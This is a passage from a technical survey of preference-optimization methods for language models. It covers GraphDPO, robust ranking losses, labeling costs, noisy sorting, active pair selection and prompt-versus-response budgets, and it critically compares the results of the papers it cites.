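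Chen and colleagues tested the models on translation and summarization. For translation, they sampled 32 candidates for each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation marked as the winner, made the results worse. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO used the tied pairs without this loss. Tied pairs also kept the policy closer to the reference model, which seems to be their main benefit.

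### Results on mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They used the reasoning version for GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500 (competition problems), and the instruction-following version for APPS (programming problems). For each method, they sampled eight responses per prompt. The table gives accuracy on the mathematics tests and the pass rate on APPS, averaged over several training runs except in the first row.

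| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 80.89 | 32.80 | 44.22 |
| GRPO | 85.59 | 84.00 | 68.67 |
| DPO on the best and worst | 87.05 | 82.70 | 68.35 |
| PRO | 88.82 | 82.30 | 68.84 |
| LiPO | 89.65 | 85.40 | 68.96 |
| MPO | 89.98 | 84.50 | 67.72 |
| SWEPO, a weighted group loss | 91.29 | 85.00 | 67.38 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 | 87.40 | 72.93 |

GraphDPO leads the next-best method by 1.1 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on MATH-500 and 4.0 on APPS. The standard deviation of its results between runs was less than a point. This doesn't include variation from the choice of test questions, and the lead on MATH-500 is only 10 questions out of 500.

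These figures are for GraphDPO without its optional *anchor*, a reference solution placed above the worse sampled responses. The anchor raised the GSM8K score by 0.3 points with eight responses per prompt and by 3.0 points with two, when often neither response is correct.

On GSM8K, most of the benefit of extra responses came by K = 4:

| Responses per prompt | GraphDPO | PRO | GraphDPO's lead, in points |
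|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 88.78 | 86.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 92.04 | 88.3 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 92.42 | 88.7 | 3.7 |

With one right and one wrong response, GraphDPO is the same as DPO. PRO should be too, since the paper's version of PRO is GraphDPO without the graph or the anchor. The 2-point gap in the first row must then come from tied pairs, which PRO has to order arbitrarily, or from chance, since the comparison used one run of each method. Ties are common. If the model answers 81% of questions correctly, two responses to the same question get the same grade at least 69% of the time.

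GraphDPO with two responses also did 1.7 points better than DPO trained on the best and worst of eight. A richer graph can't explain this, because two responses form only one pair. Perhaps the DPO baseline trained on arbitrary pairs when all eight responses were correct.

Skipping ties may therefore explain much of GraphDPO's lead over DPO and PRO, but other losses can skip them too. LiPO's original loss gives zero weight to pairs of responses with equal ratings, although Liu and colleagues class it as a strict listwise method. They did not compare GraphDPO with an all-pairs loss that skips ties, which would have been the most direct test of whether the graph itself helps.

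### Why the losses differ more than in GroupDPO's tests

GSM8K and MATH-500 answers are either right or wrong, so GraphDPO's graph always has two layers and its loss is the same as the softmax loss that Leng and colleagues tested. GraphDPO beat MPO by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH-500. When Leng and colleagues trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on fresh responses, the softmax loss averaged 47.3 across six mathematics tests and MPO averaged 47.6. On MATH-500 alone, the softmax loss scored 86.2 and MPO scored 84.6.

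One difference is that Leng and colleagues added the likelihood term for good responses, which may have evened out the losses. But the term can't be the whole explanation, because without it the softmax loss did worst of the four group losses, averaging 44.1 compared with 45.6 for MPO.

Response length may matter more. Liu and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens on GSM8K and 2,000 on MATH, which is short for a model trained to reason at length. The starting score of 32.8% on MATH-500 suggests that many responses were cut off, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within the limit. GraphDPO's score adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, while GroupDPO's averages them, so the model could learn to write shorter responses at different rates under the two methods.

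The choice of $\beta$ may also have favored GraphDPO. Liu and colleagues used 0.05 for GSM8K, 0.002 for MATH and 0.5 for APPS. If the other methods used the same values, some methods may have been poorly tuned.

APPS provides better evidence for the graph itself. Programs can pass different shares of their tests, the limit was 7,000 tokens, and GraphDPO's lead was largest on this dataset. But in a sample of 400 prompts, only 17.8% of the untrained model's sets of eight responses had three or more layers, and 53% had just one layer, so GraphDPO had nothing to compare within those sets.

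Liu and colleagues also report that GraphDPO's improvement over the untrained model grew with the number of layers:

| Layers | Improvement on APPS | Prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | +16.8 | 329 |
| 3 | +25.9 | 58 |
| 4 or more | +36.2 | 13 |

They attribute this to the graph, but the table doesn't compare GraphDPO with any other loss. The model can partly solve prompts with several layers, so almost any method might improve most on them. The first row must also include the prompts with one layer, since only about 117 of the 400 had exactly two.

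The case for GraphDPO over other losses that skip ties is still weak, because all of its results come from one model family and its developers ran all the baselines themselves.

### Rankings that may be wrong

GraphDPO's tests relied on grades from programs, which are consistent. A person or a reward model can also give a strict but mistaken order. Wu and colleagues adapt the Plackett-Luce loss to this case. They assume that the stored ranking is wrong with probability at most $\rho$, and that the true ranking could then be any other. Their robust loss prepares for the worst:

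$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{stored ranking}) + \rho \max_{\text{all rankings}} \ell.$$

Of the K! possible rankings, the one with the largest Plackett-Luce loss always runs from the lowest score to the highest, so a program can find it by sorting the scores. At each stage of a ranking, the loss adds the logarithm of the total $e^s$ of the responses not yet placed. It then subtracts the sum of all the scores, which is the same for every ranking. The loss is therefore largest when the high-scoring responses are placed last, because they then count towards the total at the most stages.

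For the ranking A, B, C, D, the ordinary loss is 2.546. The worst ranking is D, B, C, A, with a loss of 4.376. With $\rho = 0.05$, the robust loss is 2.637, and the push on A falls from +0.598 to +0.494.

The extra term pulls the scores together, which limits how confident the policy can become in any order, but it doesn't identify which rankings are wrong. With two responses and $\rho = 0.05$, the loss stops pushing their scores apart once the stored order has a probability of 95%.

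The assumption about errors is also crude. Labelers are much more likely to swap two similar responses than to reverse a whole list, but the robust loss always guards against the order that most contradicts the current scores. It also uses the same $\rho$ for every prompt. The paper's convergence guarantees hold only for a simplified policy whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features.

Wu and colleagues tested the loss on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses. They corrupted some training rankings, either by swapping the two neighbors with the closest ratings or by moving a lower-ranked response to the top. They then measured Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, on clean rankings. The robust loss in this table uses $\rho = 0.05$.

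| Corrupted training rankings | Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary | Qwen3-0.6B, robust | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| 40%, close neighbors swapped | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| 100%, close neighbors swapped | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| 40%, wrong response on top | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| 100%, wrong response on top | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

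The robust loss did slightly worse on clean data and better on all the corrupted data. Its clearest gains came when every ranking had the wrong response on top, a much higher error rate than in most real data. The other gains were at most 0.018, and results seem to vary by more than that between runs, since the paper gives 0.284 in one table and 0.261 in another for the smaller model on clean data with $\rho = 0.10$. Raising $\rho$ to 0.10 made the robust loss worse than the ordinary one in nine of the ten cases, so $\rho$ needs careful tuning.

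In another experiment, the policy wrote new responses during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. For Qwen3-8B, moving from two responses per prompt to four lowered the win rate from 25.0% to 23.8% with the ordinary loss. With the robust loss and $\rho = 0.05$, the same change raised it from 27.7% to 28.9%. Most of the robust loss's benefit appeared with only two responses, so it has little to do with longer rankings.

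A model of rankings can also allow for small errors directly. Haldar and colleagues cite RCPO, which extends ranked training to Mallows-type models. In these models, a ranking becomes less likely the further it is from a central order, so swapping two neighboring responses is a more likely error than reversing the whole order.

Some apparent errors are disagreements between groups of people. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, each with its own small set of added parameters on a shared language model. Short rankings make the groups hard to tell apart, so *MoPLEx* first lengthens the rankings with new responses from the base model. Tripling their length improved performance by 4.6% over full models trained on the original short rankings.

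## What a ranking costs to label: sorting, judging a whole list, and choosing comparisons

The losses so far assume that someone has already scored, compared or ranked the responses. That labelling is separate work, and it can grow quadratically even when training doesn't. LiPO's reward model, for example, compared all 28 pairs among eight responses. A developer can usually use far fewer labels, but each way of reducing them loses some information or some protection against mistakes.

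### Sorting and knockouts

| Method | Labels for K = 8 | Labels for K = 16 | Result if every judgement is right |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Compare every pair | 28 | 120 | full order |
| Merge sort | at most 17 | at most 49 | full order |
| Score each response once | 8 | 16 | full order apart from ties, and the gaps |
| Find the best and worst by comparing pairs | 10 | 22 | the two ends |
| Knockout | 7 | 15 | the best response |
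| Rank the whole list at once | 1 | 1 | full order |

Merge sort splits a list of K responses in half, sorts each half, and merges them by repeatedly comparing the best response left in each. When K is a power of two, this takes at most K log₂ K − K + 1 comparisons. To find just the best and worst responses, a program compares the responses in pairs, then runs a knockout among the winners to find the best and another among the losers to find the worst. A labeler who sees all the responses together can pick both in a single judgement.

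A knockout also settles some pairs that nobody compared, because if response A beats response B, A also beats every response that B has beaten. In total, it settles 12 of the 28 pairs for eight responses and 32 of the 120 pairs for 16. The settled pairs are enough for a loss that contrasts the best response with all the rest, such as the first stage of Plackett-Luce.

### When judgements are wrong

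InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If each pair has a right answer and the labelers err independently and equally often, each is wrong about 16% of the time. In a knockout among 16 responses, the best one must win four matches in a row, so at this error rate it would finish first only about half the time. Asking three labelers about each match and using the majority vote raises this to 75%, but requires 45 labels instead of 15.

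Sorting has a similar weakness, since one early error can put a response far from its proper place. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, calculate how many comparisons a reliable sort takes when each one is wrong with probability $p$. For a long list of $n$ items, the number is approximately

$$\left(\frac{1}{I(p)}+\frac{1}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}\right) n\log_2 n, \qquad I(p)=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

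The factor multiplying $n\log_2 n$ is 2.3 when 10% of judgements are wrong, 3.4 at 16% and 6.6 at 25%. With 16 responses, $n\log_2 n$ is 64, so even a 10% error rate implies about 146 comparisons, more than the 120 pairs that exist. The formula is only a rough guide for lists this short, but it suggests that much of the apparent redundancy in comparing every pair is useful when labels are noisy.

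Gu and Xu assume that errors are independent and equally likely for every pair. Neither assumption is realistic, because a language-model judge may repeat its mistake when asked again, and similar responses are harder to tell apart than very different ones. If people prefer one response 75% of the time, a majority of nine votes identifies it with 95% confidence. If they prefer it 55% of the time, this takes about 270 votes. Ren and Liu (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, study unequal error rates that the ranker doesn't know in advance. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) lists algorithms for this setting, some of which need on the order of $n^3\log n$ comparisons, more than comparing every pair once.

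An approximate order takes far fewer comparisons than an exact one. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) gives a method that may misorder nearly tied responses but needs only slightly more than $n\log n$ comparisons, multiplied by a factor that grows as the margin for a near tie shrinks. The guarantee assumes a strong form of transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

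Sorting can hide cycles in preferences. If a sorting program has found that A beats B and B beats C, it infers that A beats C without comparing them, even if C would win. The order it returns then depends on which pairs it compared first. Revealing the cycle requires comparing more pairs.

### How long people take

People seem to be more consistent when comparing two items than when rating each one. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), where participants judged computer-generated gestures, reliability between raters was 0.77 for pairs and 0.62 for a rating scale (1 is perfect agreement), and pairs took about 6 seconds less per page. In an experiment with only eight participants, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparisons slightly faster and more reliable, although they involve about twice as much reading.

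The advantage per judgement disappears if people have to compare every pair. Crowdworkers in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) preferred the rankings built from their own pairwise comparisons, but making those comparisons took longer than rating the items. The paper estimates that the two methods would take similar amounts of time if only about N log N comparisons were needed.

*Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (Jang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tested this saving. Two technicians ranked 50 brain scans by how badly movement had blurred them, and a sorting program chose each pair to compare based on the previous answers.

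| | Every pair | Sorting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comparisons | 1,225 | 209 on average |
| Time per comparison, one technician | 1.23 seconds | 3.17 seconds |
| Total time, same technician | 25.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Reliability between technicians | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Sorting cut the number of comparisons by 83% but the time by only 58%, because the technician spent longer on each one. Jang and colleagues suggest that the smaller workload encouraged more care, which could also explain the slightly better agreement, but two raters are too few to establish that.

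Text takes much longer to judge than a scan, so rereading adds more time. Suppose a prompt has 200 words and each of eight responses has 300. Reading the prompt and all the responses once means reading 2,600 words, which takes about 11 minutes at 240 words a minute. Rereading the prompt and both responses for each of the 28 pairs means reading 22,400 words, which takes about an hour and a half. A sort with 17 comparisons still requires reading 13,600 words. The gap is narrower in practice because people remember some of what they have read when comparing pairs, and look back through a long list when ranking it.

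This is the main argument for asking people to rank lists. Jiang and colleagues cite an estimate that most people can rank only five to nine things at a time. The estimate is plausible for responses because a labeler has to keep them all in mind. But none of these experiments had people rank lists of long answers, so they don't show where the limit lies.

Collecting more comparisons also doesn't remove a bias that labelers share. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs of deliberately different quality, and the better ones tended to be longer. The researchers then regenerated the worse outputs to be longer than the better ones and collected 300 matched comparisons. *JudgmentBench* estimates that about 66% of the better outputs' original advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of this may reflect real quality, since a fuller answer can be better.

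### Scoring several responses in one pass

An automatic judge can save the rereading too. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built a reward model for questions about images and videos that scores all the responses in one model pass:

1. Put the prompt first, followed by the responses, with a special token between them.
2. Run the model once over the whole sequence.
3. Take the model's internal representation at the last token of each response.
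4. Pass each representation through a small two-layer network to get that response's score.

Training uses the loss from the first stage of Plackett-Luce to raise the score of the best response relative to the others. The 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 436,000 preference examples, 35% of which had more than two ranked responses.

Scoring responses together saves more when the prompt makes up more of the input. If the prompt has $P$ tokens and each of $K$ responses has $L$, scoring them separately processes $K(P+L)$ tokens and scoring them together processes $P+KL$. For four 100-token answers about a 12,000-token video, the ratio is 3.9. For four 300-token answers to a 200-token text prompt, it is 1.4. With four responses, Yang and colleagues measured a speedup of up to 3.9 times on videos and about 2 times on images. A program could get much of the same saving while scoring each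 response independently if it stored and reused the model's intermediate values for the prompt.

The model averaged 71.2% accuracy across six benchmarks, compared with 69.5% for GPT-5 and 66.9% for the best open model tested. Two base models were each trained on the same 73,000 examples, once to score responses together and once to score them separately. Joint scoring raised one model's average from 54.0% to 64.8%, but the other's only from 63.0% to 65.1%. The second model did better on three of the six benchmarks when it scored responses separately.

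Joint scoring makes a response's position matter. The model reads from left to right, so a response's score can depend on the responses before it but not on those after it. Yang and colleagues shuffle the responses during training to discourage a preference for particular positions. They timed the model with up to 16 responses but tested its accuracy with at most four.

They also used the scores to train a policy with GRPO, drawing four responses for each of 50,000 prompts. Its win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. A policy trained with a reward model that scores responses separately reached 55.8%. Another run with separate scores collapsed into repeating exclamation marks. The comparison isn't quite even, because the runs with separate scores used different learning rates and penalties for drifting from the starting model.

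### One list or six pairs

A language model can also choose from a list without special training. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of finding the best of four responses: asking the judge about all six pairs and counting wins, or showing it all four and asking for the best. The table shows the percentage of times the judge's choice matched the human ranking. Random guessing would match 25% of the time.

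| Judge | Images, six pairs | Images, one list | Videos, six pairs | Videos, one list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9 | 72.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8 | 67.5 | 49.9 | 50.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 65.0 | 52.1 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| R1-Reward | 58.8 | 40.0 | 44.9 | 36.0 |

For the two strongest judges, both released in 2025, asking one question worked as well as asking six. Some weaker judges lost a lot of accuracy, so a developer should test a judge on lists before relying on it. These results cover only the choice of the best response, and mistakes further down a ranking could be more common.

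Longer lists may need to be judged more than once. Rotating a list of 16 so that every response appears once in each position takes 16 calls, compared with 240 for judging every pair in both orders. The list can instead be split. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) simulates a method that ranks texts in small groups, which can overlap to make the groups comparable. Five groups of four, each sharing one response with the next, would cover 16 responses in five calls.

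### Ranked lists for training a robot

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested ranked lists on a simulated robot arm. The arm attempts a task, and a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judges which images show the most progress. These judgements train a reward model, which then trains the arm. The researchers compared pairs with ranked lists of three, four or five images.

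Most methods used four queries in each of 182 rounds, or 728 in total. RL-VLM-F, an earlier pairwise method, makes two calls per pair, one to analyze the images and one to choose between them. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

| Feedback | Calls | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pairs | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, RL-VLM-F | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
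| Lists of three | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Lists of four | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Lists of five | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Lists of three, one per round | 182 | 49% | – | – |
| True reward | – | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The last list method used a quarter of the calls, but its success rate was 40 percentage points lower than with ordinary pairs. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 85% across five runs, so even this gap isn't statistically significant. Katkuri and colleagues emphasize that it matched or beat RL-VLM-F in two of the five runs. This is weak evidence that one list can replace several pairs.

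At 728 calls, lists of five can hold almost seven times as much information as pairs, yet they did worse on the drawer and button tasks, so the reward model probably didn't lack rankings. On the door task, the true reward led to success every time, while no set of judgements led to success more than 54% of the time. This suggests that the quality of the judgements was the main limit.

The researchers also split the same rankings into pairs and trained on those. This did better than Plackett-Luce in six of the nine comparisons, but no difference was significant after they corrected for multiple tests, so these results give no reason to stop splitting rankings into pairs.

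### Getting more from each comparison

A better-or-worse label doesn't show whether a comparison was close or obvious. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) recovers part of this information by ranking the comparisons by apparent strength of preference. For example, if several labelers judge each pair, a unanimous verdict suggests a stronger preference than a split one.

Suppose a group of comparisons runs from strongest to weakest, and $\Delta_i$ is the predicted reward of the winner minus that of the loser in comparison $i$. The loss is

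$$\ell=\sum_i\Big(\log\big(1+\sum_{j\ge i}e^{\Delta_j}\big)-\Delta_i\Big).$$

This is a Plackett-Luce loss over comparisons, with an imaginary item of strength zero in last place. The imaginary item contributes the 1 in the formula, and ranking it last trains the model to score every winner above its loser. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

For example, let A, B and D have predicted rewards of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.0. All labelers prefer A to D, but they are divided on A and B. Ordinary training pushes both gaps wider, by 0.269 for A and D and by 0.310 for A and B. ResponseRank pushes the gap between A and D wider by 0.543 and the gap between A and B narrower by 0.064, because the current rewards make the two preferences look too similar in strength.

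In simulations, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences with four annotations per pair, ResponseRank used agreement between annotators to raise the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 points. It matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

That may not be a 30% saving in labels, because a developer who normally buys one judgement per pair would have to buy several to measure agreement. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried cheaper signals. Response time, which they compared only within each annotator's work, performed poorly, perhaps because annotators were filling in other questions at the same time. Asking annotators whether a preference was slight or clear gained only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

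### Choosing which pairs to label

*Active selection* uses a model trained on earlier labels to choose the next comparison. Melikidze and colleagues' DRTS method pairs a response that seems strong with one that seems weak. It uses a group of small networks that each predict a response's reward. The average prediction is the estimate, and the spread measures uncertainty. Adding a multiple of the spread to the average gives an upper bound, and subtracting it gives a lower bound.

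InfoMax labels the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, which it identifies by the widest range of plausible win probabilities. DeltaUCB, another method that Melikidze and colleagues propose, instead chooses the pair with the largest gap between one response's upper bound and the other's lower bound.

Suppose three responses have estimated rewards of 1.5, 0.6 and −0.5, with margins of error of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2. InfoMax picks the first and second, because the first's chance of beating the second could be anywhere from 45% to 88%. DeltaUCB picks the first and third, whose rewards could differ by as much as 2.4. The result of that comparison will probably be less surprising, but the pair gives DPO a clearer contrast.

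| Selection method | Average gain after DPO, in points | Gain on RewardBench 2, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

For DPO, InfoMax, which selects pairs by uncertainty alone, did worse than random selection. DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 labeled pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 chosen at random. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match training on a full dataset built without active selection.

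The method saves labels but can require more generated text. It chooses from 30 responses per prompt, so even 5,000 prompts require 150,000 responses, more than the 120,000 in 60,000 random pairs. It therefore makes most sense when judgements cost much more than generation, as they do with human experts.

The variety of the responses probably matters too. Oh and colleagues, who found no consistent advantage over random pairs, drew all their candidates from the policy itself, whereas Melikidze and colleagues used 30 different models. The two studies also tested different selection rules, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. Choosing pairs carefully can't make up for a judge that rewards the wrong things. With a weak judge, some policies won over 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

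A developer can also narrow the list before any labeling. *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai and Honda, 2024) selects a small set of good and varied responses and labels only those. It reports better results than standard DPO with the same labeling budget. Han and colleagues also generate a large pool but fix the number of comparisons in advance, so the amount of labeling does not depend on how many pairs the pool contains.

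### More prompts or more responses?

With a fixed budget, labeling more responses per prompt means covering fewer prompts. For pairs drawn at random, a simple calculation favors more prompts. Let $V_b$ be the variation in the gradient between prompts and $V_w$ the variation between pairs from the same prompt. With $B$ labels in total and $m$ for each prompt, the variance of the average gradient is

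$$\frac{V_b+V_w/m}{B/m}=\frac{mV_b+V_w}{B}.$$

This is smallest when $m=1$. Labels on the same prompt provide overlapping information, so a second label is more useful on a new prompt. The calculation assumes that every label costs the same and that extra responses don't improve the quality of the text.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* and reached the opposite conclusion. They started with pairs from HH-RLHF and added responses from two other models, Alpaca and Curie. The first three columns of results all use 48,000 responses in total. The figures are average scores from a reward model.

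| Training | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses | 3,000 prompts, 4 responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PRO, OPT-1.3B | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 | 54.19 |
| Supervised, OPT-1.3B | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 | 53.03 |
| PRO, LLaMA-7B | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 | 55.35 |
| Supervised, LLaMA-7B | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 | 56.14 |

Four responses scored 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than two. Song and colleagues count one annotation per response, which suits a judge that scores responses individually. If each pairwise comparison needs its own label, 12,000 lists of four could require 72,000 labels, three times as many as 24,000 pairs. But longer lists still do better in the last column, where 3,000 prompts have at most 18,000 pairs to label and all four results are slightly better than with 24,000 prompts and two responses.

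Much of this gain may come from better text, since a list of four is more likely to include a good response than a shorter list. Supervised training, which uses only the top response, gained about as much as PRO. A reward model, rather than people, ranked the lists. Every run had the same number of training steps, so PRO processed more text with longer lists.

Which prompts a developer labels may matter as much as how many they label. A model learns little from a prompt whose responses are all about equally good, however many labels the prompt gets. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks prompts by how much a model's preferences vary across pairs of responses. Training on the top 10% of human-annotated prompts gave better results than training on all of them.

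Whether to label more prompts or more responses per prompt therefore remains an open question. Song and colleagues' experiment used small, older models and at most four responses per prompt. Answering the question would take human labels, longer lists, and responses from a single source, so that longer lists didn't also contain better text.
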